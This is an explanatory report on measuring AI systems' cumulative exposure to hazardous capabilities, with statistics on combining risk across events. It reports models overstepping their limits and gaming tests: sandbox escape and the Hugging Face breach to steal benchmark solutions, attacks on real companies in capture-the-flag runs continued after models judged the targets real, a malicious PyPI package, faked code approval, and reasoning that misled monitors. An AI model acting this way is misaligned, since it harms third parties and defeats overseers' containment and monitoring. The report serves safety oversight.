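# Tracking an AI system's cumulative exposure to hazardous capabilities across red-teaming and deployment

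## What does cumulative exposure to hazardous capabilities mean?

Some AI models have hazardous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone work with a dangerous virus. Over such a model's life, its developer trains it and measures what it can do, authorised testers try to make it or its protections fail (red-teaming), the developer's staff use it for their work, and outside customers may eventually get access. Each occasion on which a person or an outside computer system could encounter the hazardous capability is an exposure event, and cumulative exposure is the sum of those events over the model's life. Interpreting that sum also requires knowing which safeguards (refusal training, blocking filters, monitoring, account bans) were in force at each event.

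"Cumulative exposure to hazardous capabilities" is a description, not an established metric. No developer, regulator or standards body appears to have adopted a lifetime total, or even a common unit for one. The idea still matters because developers make most safety decisions about a single moment, usually the release of one version, while the chances for something to go wrong add up across red-teaming and deployment.

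### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from the US company Anthropic, is a convenient example because several of its dates are public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, the company announced the model and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan a general release, on the grounds that the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. Mythos Preview's history roughly fits this division.

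Exposure begins before training ends. During training, Anthropic kept "helpful-only" snapshots of Mythos Preview, versions without the usual safeguards, alongside the standard model. Models in training also run code and use tools, normally inside a closed software environment called a sandbox. If the sandbox leaks, they may be able to reach outside systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run that used tools. The early part of a model's exposure record, the log of its exposure events, may therefore be incomplete.

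Capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Evaluators often switch the safeguards off for this, because a refusal shows only that a safeguard worked on that occasion, not whether the model could have completed the task. Developers need to know what the model can do because safeguards can fail and some people inside the company may use versions without them. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that testing before any mitigations shows a model's base level of risk, so developers can then decide what protection it needs. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview this way, running influence-operation evaluations on helpful-only variants to isolate raw ability. It also gave a helpful-only snapshot to participants in a virology trial and compared them with people who had an older model or no model at all. That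 trial measured uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. It was also a set of exposure events, because its participants worked with an unprotected model.

Ahmad and colleagues note two drawbacks of the method. Very early snapshots are harder to use and less helpful, so they can understate what the finished model will do, and results may be obsolete once the developer updates the system. A more serious drawback is that the clearest tests of a hazardous capability are those with the fewest safeguards to stop the model from affecting the outside world. Business Standard reports in *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* that the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the AI platform Hugging Face were running without their usual guardrails.

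Red-teaming overlaps with capability evaluation but usually involves attacking the safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues list four levels of access that a red team might get: snapshots with no mitigations, partly protected versions, fully protected versions, and the live product. An hour of red-teaming an unmitigated snapshot is a very different exposure from an hour on the live product. Only the live product shows the protections exactly as users encounter them, but by then users already have access to the model.

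Internal use can be the largest source of events before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes in this category the use of models to write code, run experiments, and train, evaluate and monitor other models, often with high autonomy and access to sensitive systems. OpenAI says nearly all its employees use coding agents, according to *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026). At Anthropic, an earlier version of Mythos Preview was preparing code-related material for an employee and posted it on a public web page against that person's wishes. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* classifies this as reckless leaking.

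Release then multiplies the number of people with access, by an amount that depends on the form of release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among the options. Mythos Preview had a gated release. In June 2026 Anthropic put a model of similar ability on general sale. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes one underlying model with two names. Fable 5 is for the public and has strict blocking classifiers (programs that screen requests), while Mythos 5 is for selected organisations and has some of those safeguards lifted. The November versions keep this division. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

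Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so exposure could be recorded by product or by model. Recording it by product would split a single model's record in two, while recording it by model would combine Fable's users, whose access to the capability is filtered, with Mythos's users, who have much more direct access. Recording by model loses less information, provided that every entry notes the safeguards in force.

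### Capability, exposure and harm

A model that can find an unknown flaw in a web browser and write a program to exploit it has that capability even when nobody is using it. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, "with the right tools and access", OpenAI's Astra model can find and exploit new flaws across many well-protected systems. Exposure occurs when someone with access could use the capability. Harm occurs when an attacker runs the program against people who have not yet updated their browsers and succeeds in breaking in.

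Exposure often has good results. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has spent 2026 using successive Claude models to search its own code, and one of its engineers told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Each of those searches was an exposure event, and the work helped make Firefox safer. A large total therefore means many exposure events, but not necessarily much damage. The danger of each event depends on who was involved and what safeguards were in place.

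Risk is another separate quantity, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises writers on AI for using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. "Exposure" has no settled meaning either. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), it refers to whatever a source of harm might affect. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses it for the extent to which an organisation's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. A hospital that schedules its surgery with AI would be highly exposed in the survey's sense, even if nobody there ever encountered a hazardous capability.

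### What accumulates

People's access to hazardous capabilities accumulates as more testers, staff and customers use the system and make more requests. This kind of exposure matters most for deliberate misuse, and it is the kind that safeguards such as refusals and account bans address.

The model's own contact with outside systems accumulates separately. This contact doesn't have to involve a malicious person, as Mythos Preview's public posting shows. Longer tasks make it more likely. OpenAI observes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that long-running models' persistence gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI found kinds of failure that pre-release evaluations had missed, and it paused access.

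Exposure may also change the model itself, because red-team findings feed into later rounds of training. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, then used the attacks the testers found to strengthen their safeguards. After an update like this, earlier entries in the exposure record describe a previous version of the system. However, an assistant can seem to change when the model has not, since it can adapt within a conversation or retrieve stored notes about a user without any change to its parameters (the numbers that training sets).

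Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) draw that last distinction in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, an October paper on a subject that sounds almost the same as this report's. They argue that accumulation is "more than a count of small failures" and define accumulative AI risk as risk that develops through "the repetition, ordering, persistence, or feedback of user–AI interactions". Repetition can make a claim more credible to the person who keeps hearing it. Ordering matters because a request for personal information may succeed only after trust has grown. Persistence includes memory that carries a mistaken assumption from one session to the next, and feedback occurs when an answer shapes the user's next question.

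Their concept is broader than cumulative exposure to hazardous capabilities. Their case study concerns sycophancy (undue agreement with the user), manipulation and loss of privacy, none of which requires a model that could help build a weapon. The harm can be a gradual narrowing of someone's judgment, with no single bad answer in the history. They present this as a mechanism to investigate and do not claim to have shown that repeated use is harmful. Their warning about counts still applies to hazardous capabilities, because a tally omits the order of events, and a series of innocuous questions may mean something different when one person asks all of them.

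### Choosing a unit

The natural unit in capability evaluation is the run, one attempt by a model at one test task. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 3.1% of these tests, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. If both models faced about 1,800 scenarios, that is roughly 56 times for Mythos 5.2 and 700 for Mythos 5. Runs are easy to count and repeat, but they provide little evidence about very rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out this limit.

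Once people are involved, one can count queries (single requests), whole conversations, the people who have access, or the hours they spend. Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn tests of Mythos 5.1 separately, since a model may handle an isolated request differently from the tenth in a series. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, discusses a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2 that had two scenarios with 16 participants each and a benchmark of 16 hours for the task. That makes 32 places, or about 512 participant-hours if everyone took the full time, but the number of queries is unknown.

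The choice can reverse a comparison between two models. In the invented example below, Model A is an agent that only a company's staff may use, and Model B is a chat product sold to the public.

| Unit | Model A | Model B | Higher total |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Evaluation runs | 200,000 | 10,000 | A |
| Queries | 30,000,000 | 2,000,000 | A |
| Conversations | 60,000 | 400,000 | B |
| People with access | 500 | 20,000 | B |
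| Red-team hours | 400 | 3,000 | B |

Model A works through long tasks and averages 500 queries per conversation, most of them sent by its own software. Model B averages five. Model A has fifteen times Model B's exposure when measured by queries, but one fortieth when measured by people. Both figures are correct, but they suit different risks. For a failure that might turn up in any answer, queries seem the better measure because each one is another chance for it to appear, though those chances combine according to probability and can't simply be added. For misuse, the number and kind of people probably matter more. Five hundred vetted employees who send millions of routine coding requests are less of a misuse concern than twenty thousand strangers.

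Red-team hours are the odd unit in the table. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a measure called Cumulative Red-Team Hours, in which each evaluator's hours *h* are multiplied by a weight for independence *ι* and a weight for access *α*:

$$CRTH = \sum_i h_i \cdot \iota_i \cdot \alpha_i$$

The illustrative access weights run from 1.0 for full access to a model's internals down to 0.2 for outside use through an ordinary interface. A hundred hours by a fully independent evaluator with the lowest access would count as 20. A hundred hours by company staff with full access would count as 50, if their independence weight were 0.5. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders that still need calibration. The total measures testing effort, although its name suggests exposure. In Mehta's scheme, a low total calls for stronger precautions because little testing leaves more uncertainty.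 Many hours of testing do not guarantee reliable results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that results vary with the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools, and that finding no problem does not show the risk to be low.

Counts of blocked requests are also a misleading measure of exposure. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and said that the safeguards were as robust as before. The drop could just mean there were fewer false alarms. The counts also leave out dangerous requests that the classifier misses, which are the ones most important to record.

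### The missing ledger

These counts have no common unit, and no standard ledger combines them. Charnock and colleagues find no standard procedure even for reporting on models that companies use internally. They suggest disclosures in several units: the approximate number of employees with access, the share of internal computing in tokens (small pieces of text) or processor-hours, and the length of time a model works without human steering. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report how many people have each tier of access. Some writers have proposed risk budgets, fixed allowances that a developer's activities would use up, but a budget also needs a common unit.

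Some of the records needed to total a model's exposure exist. In September 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers keep agents' transcripts in tamper-proof storage, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, and not internal or external deployment. Monitoring everything is also expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Retention rules are another limit. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required users to accept 30 days of data retention, partly to help it detect new attacks, and said it would delete the data afterwards. Anyone who later wanted a lifetime total for that model would have to rely on whatever counts the company had made before deleting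 the conversations.

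## What did developers find when they went back over their records?

A developer that keeps transcripts can go back and count exposure events that nobody noticed when they happened. Anthropic did this twice in 2026, on a very large scale. A breach involving another developer's models led it to search its own cybersecurity evaluations, and it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It also searched eleven months of conversations between its models and the contractors who rate their answers, from a period when the filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons were not running.

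### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced in mid-July 2026 that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyberattack skills.

As is common in capability evaluations, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left its usual classifiers off, so it relied on the network to contain the models. The test machines had no direct internet connection and could install software packages only through an internal server, which fetched and stored copies. The models used a substantial amount of computing to look for a way out and found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software. They exploited it and moved through OpenAI's research environment until they reached a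 machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the solutions from its production database.

OpenAI found more affected parties as it went back over its models' activity. By 28 July it had found that the models used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident. The models relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the remaining two. OpenAI also found a few accounts that models had entered during other evaluations, but nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach.

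Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, more than three weeks before the disclosure. Responders traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI therefore had a relevant entry in its records in June, but its staff underestimated it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

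### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

On Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company halted all its cyber evaluations the same day after finding suspicious transcripts, and had identified three incidents by Friday. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the three incidents involved six of those runs.

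All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a piece of secret text. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, built the environments. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's released products. They still had their ordinary safety training, unlike helpful-only versions.

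Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation. The scenario's fictional target company happened to share its name with a real website, and when Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real site. It extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

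Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident in a single run. Inside the fictional environment, it found instructions telling new employees to install a software package that did not exist. It then published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To create a PyPI account, it needed an email address, and most email providers require a phone number. The model tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, failed, and then found a free email provider that did not require one. The package was publicly available for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner. The model obtained the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

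In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet after failing to reach its fictional one. It broke into one company's application using well-known methods, such as reading credentials from an exposed debugging page. Later in the run, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

By 30 July Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had existed for about three months without Anthropic, Irregular or the victims noticing it. An exposure record based only on incidents reported at the time would have included none of them.

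### The transcripts that the search missed

The July search used an AI agent to find relevant transcripts, but it missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was going to investigate the incidents. The missed set contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after it was unable to abort its task. The total rose to seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model.

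US congressman Greg Casar's office had already raised questions about the 141,006 figure. After Anthropic replied on 24 August to his request for information, his office sent a follow-up letter listing points that the reply had not fully answered. These included which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The January break-in showed that there had been at least one more.

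Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all the transcripts from the team that runs its cyber tests, as well as transcripts from many evaluations on other subjects, training environments, and subagents (helper models that a main model starts for part of a task). The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

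The scan provided much better evidence than the July search, mainly because it did not depend on anyone guessing correctly which evaluations might have had a connection. It is harder to know how many incidents the scan could have missed. It found all four known cases, but Anthropic knew about those before it designed the scan, and four is a small test. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, if its misses were independent.

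An AI reviewer can be misled by the reasoning in the transcripts it reads. In separate tests, Anthropic checked whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have caught the incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was a simulation. The wide scan did find that case, so it seems harder to mislead. But an AI reviewer may still be least reliable on the transcripts that matter most, in which a model has explained away what it was doing.

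The full transcripts also led Anthropic to change its explanation. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence the models saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did little to change Mythos 5's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

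The same method made the research model look worse. Anthropic had treated the model's decision to stop as a cautiously hopeful sign, but in most of the reruns it kept attacking. It may have stopped the first time only by chance. If the log had recorded only the outcome, it would have shown that the model stopped when it should, and nobody could have tested whether it would stop again.

### Turning the counts into rates

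The July search found six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate is a poor estimate of the chance that an evaluation run will end in an attack on a real system.

One problem is that the runs are clustered. The four Opus 4.7 runs used the same model, scenario and faulty network, so it isn't surprising that they failed in the same way. If all six runs had been independent events, the standard 95% interval for a count of rare events would put the underlying rate between about 1 in 64,000 and 1 in 11,000. Counting three independent incidents instead puts the incident rate between about 1 in 230,000 and 1 in 16,000, a proportionally much wider range. Even three may be too many, because all the incidents occurred in one partner's environments, which had internet access by mistake. As a prediction for that partner's next batch of environments, the past rate would be far too low if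 they had the same fault and far too high if it had been fixed.

The denominator is a bigger problem. Anthropic counted 141,006 runs in which Claude *could have obtained* internet access, a broader category than runs in which a connection was open. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes the figure to mean that Claude had open, unintended access that many times, which is more than Anthropic's wording supports. If, for illustration, 600 of the runs had an open connection, the rate among those would be 1 in 100, and the other 140,406 runs would be nearly irrelevant to what Claude does when it finds one.

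Tests that deliberately allowed internet access suggest that models can act against real targets at a high rate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In late July the institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access and without the normal safeguards. In ten runs, or about 1 in 12, the models acted autonomously against real targets. In the most serious run, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for the change.

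Anthropic found higher rates still in its own reconstruction, a simulated capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic designed the task to reproduce the failure, so these rates should not be applied to evaluations in general. They do suggest that the overall rate of 1 in 23,500 was low more because the dangerous situation was rare than because the models showed restraint.

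The run from the January incident was not among the 141,006, so adding it does not make the rate 7 in 141,006. A correct rate would also need the missed transcripts in the denominator. All seven runs are among the 481 million transcripts of the wider scan, and dividing by that number gives about 1 in 69 million. That is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate, even though Anthropic had found one more bad run, because the wider scan included a huge number of transcripts from work unrelated to attacking computers. The two counts may also use different units, since a single run that uses subagents can leave several logs.

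At least seven runs, in four incidents, led to unauthorised access to real systems in the first seven months of 2026. Opus 4.7 accounts for four of these runs and Mythos 5 for one, but there is no way to tell which model was more likely to attack without knowing how many runs each had in the faulty environments.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic's other retrospective count, which is much larger, covers people's access to its models. AI companies employ contractors to converse with models and rate their answers, then use the ratings in training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that this work had gone on without an important safeguard, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first released models with these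 classifiers in May 2025 but did not apply them to its human feedback platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no warnings reached a reviewer. The only way to look for misuse afterwards was to go back to the raw conversations, which Anthropic still had.

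The people involved were contractors vetted by outside vendors. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even a low-level malicious actor. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 one of the vendors could probably have hired someone with bad intentions, for instance as a red-teamer.

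Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message a person had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
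| Total | 1,197 | at least 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts, although a handful of conversations contained information that could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. Almost 95% of the 1,197 flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, so the total mostly reflects how much authorised testing took place on the platforms. Dividing it by the 133 million exchanges does not give a meaningful rate, because a transcript can contain many exchanges.

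The result is reassuring about the 62 transcripts, because people read all of them, but less so about the 378, because staff read only a random sample of 30. Anthropic identified red-teaming as a likely route for a malicious applicant, and someone who took such a job to extract dangerous information would leave transcripts that look much like a conscientious tester's. There may well have been no concerning transcripts among the 378, but finding none in the sample is statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as many as about 34. Reading the remaining 348 would have been a small job compared with scanning 133 million exchanges, and it would have covered the route that Anthropic was worried about.

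The review also depends on how often Sonnet 5 missed a harmful message, because conversations it did not flag did not reach the staff who read the 62.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the episode increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. As ai.rud.is explains the argument, serious help with a biological weapon would require repeated interaction over weeks. But conversation length is a poor test of repeated interaction, because the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each and a person can return to a topic in many short conversations. It would be more useful to group the transcripts by person and look at each person's whole history. thezvi also doubts that serious help would require repeated interaction, since someone stuck on one particular step might need only one good answer.

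Even so, this large exposure seems to have led to little or no harm. Most of the 50,000 contractors were presumably doing the job they had been hired for, and few people want to make biological weapons. The size of the exposure matters more as evidence about Anthropic's controls. The company had believed that a central safeguard covered its models, but for eleven months it did not cover one of their largest groups of users.

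### Why Anthropic revised its February rating

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), published while the classifiers were still off, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August, Anthropic raised that rating to low for the risk its models had posed in February.

The February assessment had left the human feedback platforms out of its list of places where risk could arise, so Anthropic had wrongly assumed that a safeguard was working there. Correcting the exposure record was enough to change the rating, even though the models' abilities had not changed and Anthropic had not found anyone misusing them. The discovery also made Anthropic less confident in its other assumptions, because it saw "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Such gaps matter because a person who finds a route that the classifiers don't cover doesn't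 need to trick them. thezvi, who is critical of much of the August report, thinks that undiscovered gaps are the right thing to worry about.

The ratings are too coarse to show how much the 133 million exchanges contributed to the change. They are verbal labels, and thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. The revision shows which way the new information moved Anthropic's judgment, but it doesn't give a probability.

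In August, Anthropic also raised a separate rating from very low to low. This was its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which it raised because of the recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher label because of increased uncertainty.

### What a usable record contains

An October 2026 proposal called for every evaluation to leave a receipt. That year's incidents show fairly clearly what the receipt would need to contain, and most of that information would be just as useful for contractors' conversations and internal use.

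The record would have to identify the exact version of the model. The four evaluation incidents involved four models, including an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 and a research model that Anthropic never planned to release. A record that listed only released products would omit two of these models. Even when a model has a public name, developers need the number of runs for each version to tell whether a newer version behaves better or has had fewer opportunities to behave badly.

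It is hard to record which safeguards are in force, because a developer can be wrong about them. Before April 2026, Anthropic might have written "biological classifiers on" beside the contractors' traffic in good faith. A better record would be a log, generated by the classifier, of every message it checked, including the ones it allowed. That log would have been empty for the feedback platforms, which would have been hard to overlook for a service with 50,000 users, some of whom were deliberately asking for dangerous material. This only works if turning off a safeguard cannot also turn off its log.

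Network access needs the same treatment. Anthropic wrote in its prompts that there was no internet connection, and both the company and its partner believed this. Anthropic later said that carefully checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A receipt could include the result of such a check at the start of each run, along with the list of systems that the model was allowed to attack. The prompts in the four incidents did not include that list. Reruns with Opus 4.7 suggest that it matters, because the model went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

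A list of authorised users is not enough to establish who had access. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. The key gave them access to several models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, with no classifiers blocking biological content. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. A list of people permitted to use Mythos Preview in that way would not have included these contractors, but logs of the key's use could show what they had done with it. thezvi notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs.

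The transcript is the most valuable part of the record. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started subagents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also outside monitoring. People found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. In the cyber incidents, researchers had transcripts, so they could read the models' reasoning, rerun the models from the decisive moments and correct their first explanation.

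Keeping transcripts has drawbacks. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their data, and they may object to the 30-day retention it now wants for its most capable models. Stored evaluations can also leak into training data. For internal evaluations, the argument for keeping complete transcripts is strong, because no customer's privacy is at stake and the January incident was discovered only about seven months later, after a 30-day limit would have erased the transcripts.

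Developers can store transcripts that nobody reads. According to the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's main offline monitor for internal traffic sampled 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic that showed signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of everything else. After further filtering, researchers read about 50 cases a week. The blog reports that all the cyber incidents occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. In October 2026, METR reported a gap at OpenAI too, which had not been monitoring some of its training runs.

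Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced models as agents, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Because the evaluation incidents happened in environments that an outside company had built, Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Outside testers hold part of a model's exposure record, so a developer that wants a complete record will need their network settings and transcripts as well as its own.

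## Does risk add up over repeated attempts?

Even a complete exposure record only counts events. Estimating risk from it requires the chance of harm at each event and a rule for combining those chances. Adding them works well while the total is small but increasingly overstates the risk as the total grows.

### Where addition works and where it fails

Suppose that event *i* has a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of a harmful outcome, such as a model giving someone usable instructions for a weapon. The chance that it ends without harm is 1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*. If the events are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another, the chance that all of them end without harm is the product of these terms. Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful outcome in *n* events, is whatever remains:

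$$R = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If two independent events each have a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Adding the two probabilities gives 20%, because the sum counts the 1% of cases in which both cause harm twice over instead of once.

The sum can overstate aggregate risk but never understate it, even when the events are dependent. Let *X* be the number of harmful outcomes. Its average is the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the events influence one another. A case with at least one harm adds 1 to the count of bad cases and at least 1 to the count of harms, so

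$$P(X \ge 1) \le E[X] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

With a probability of 0.00001 per event, the two quantities start almost equal and then separate:

| Independent events | Sum of the probabilities | Aggregate risk |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If the probabilities of harm from each attempt add up to 10, the average number of harmful outcomes is 10, but the probability of at least one can't be more than 1. The two are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and a footnote puts the chance of at least one harmful output at about 1. The average is one a day, but the chance of at least one is 63%, so more than a third of days would have none. As a working rule, adding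 the probabilities gives the chance of at least one harmful output with a relative error of up to about 5%, as long as the sum stays below 0.1.

The assumption that events are independent is usually the doubtful one, as it was for Anthropic's clustered evaluation runs. Suppose a safeguard has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw. With the flaw, each event has a 0.001 chance of harm, and without it there is no risk. The average risk per event is 0.00001, as in the table, but the chance of at least one harm over 100,000 events is about 1% instead of 63%. The average number of harms is still one, because the flaw would cause about 100 harms if it existed. This kind of dependence makes a first harm less likely but a cluster of harms more likely. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the first harm would be.

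Dependence between attempts can also raise the risk above what isolated tests suggest, because an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next try. The sum remains an upper bound only if it uses the higher probabilities of later attempts. The formula also treats each answer as harmful or harmless by itself, so it leaves out harm from information that someone combines across answers.

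### Why averages mislead

Suppose an attacker tries each of 100 dangerous queries 100 times, and the average success rate is 1% per try. If every query has the same 1% rate, each has a 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> chance of succeeding at least once, so the attacker succeeds on about 63 of them. If one query always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but the attacker succeeds on only one query, however many times they try.

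For a single pass through the list, the comparison goes the other way. With equal rates, one try per query has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. With the unequal rates, it is certain to. In general, for independent events with an average probability of *p̄*,

$$1 - (1 - \bar p)^n \;\le\; R \;\le\; n\bar p$$

The left side is exact when all the probabilities are equal, and any difference among them raises the aggregate risk. So when risks are uneven, fewer queries ever break, but the first harmful answer tends to come sooner. If a developer reports only an average attack success rate, readers can't work out the size of either effect.

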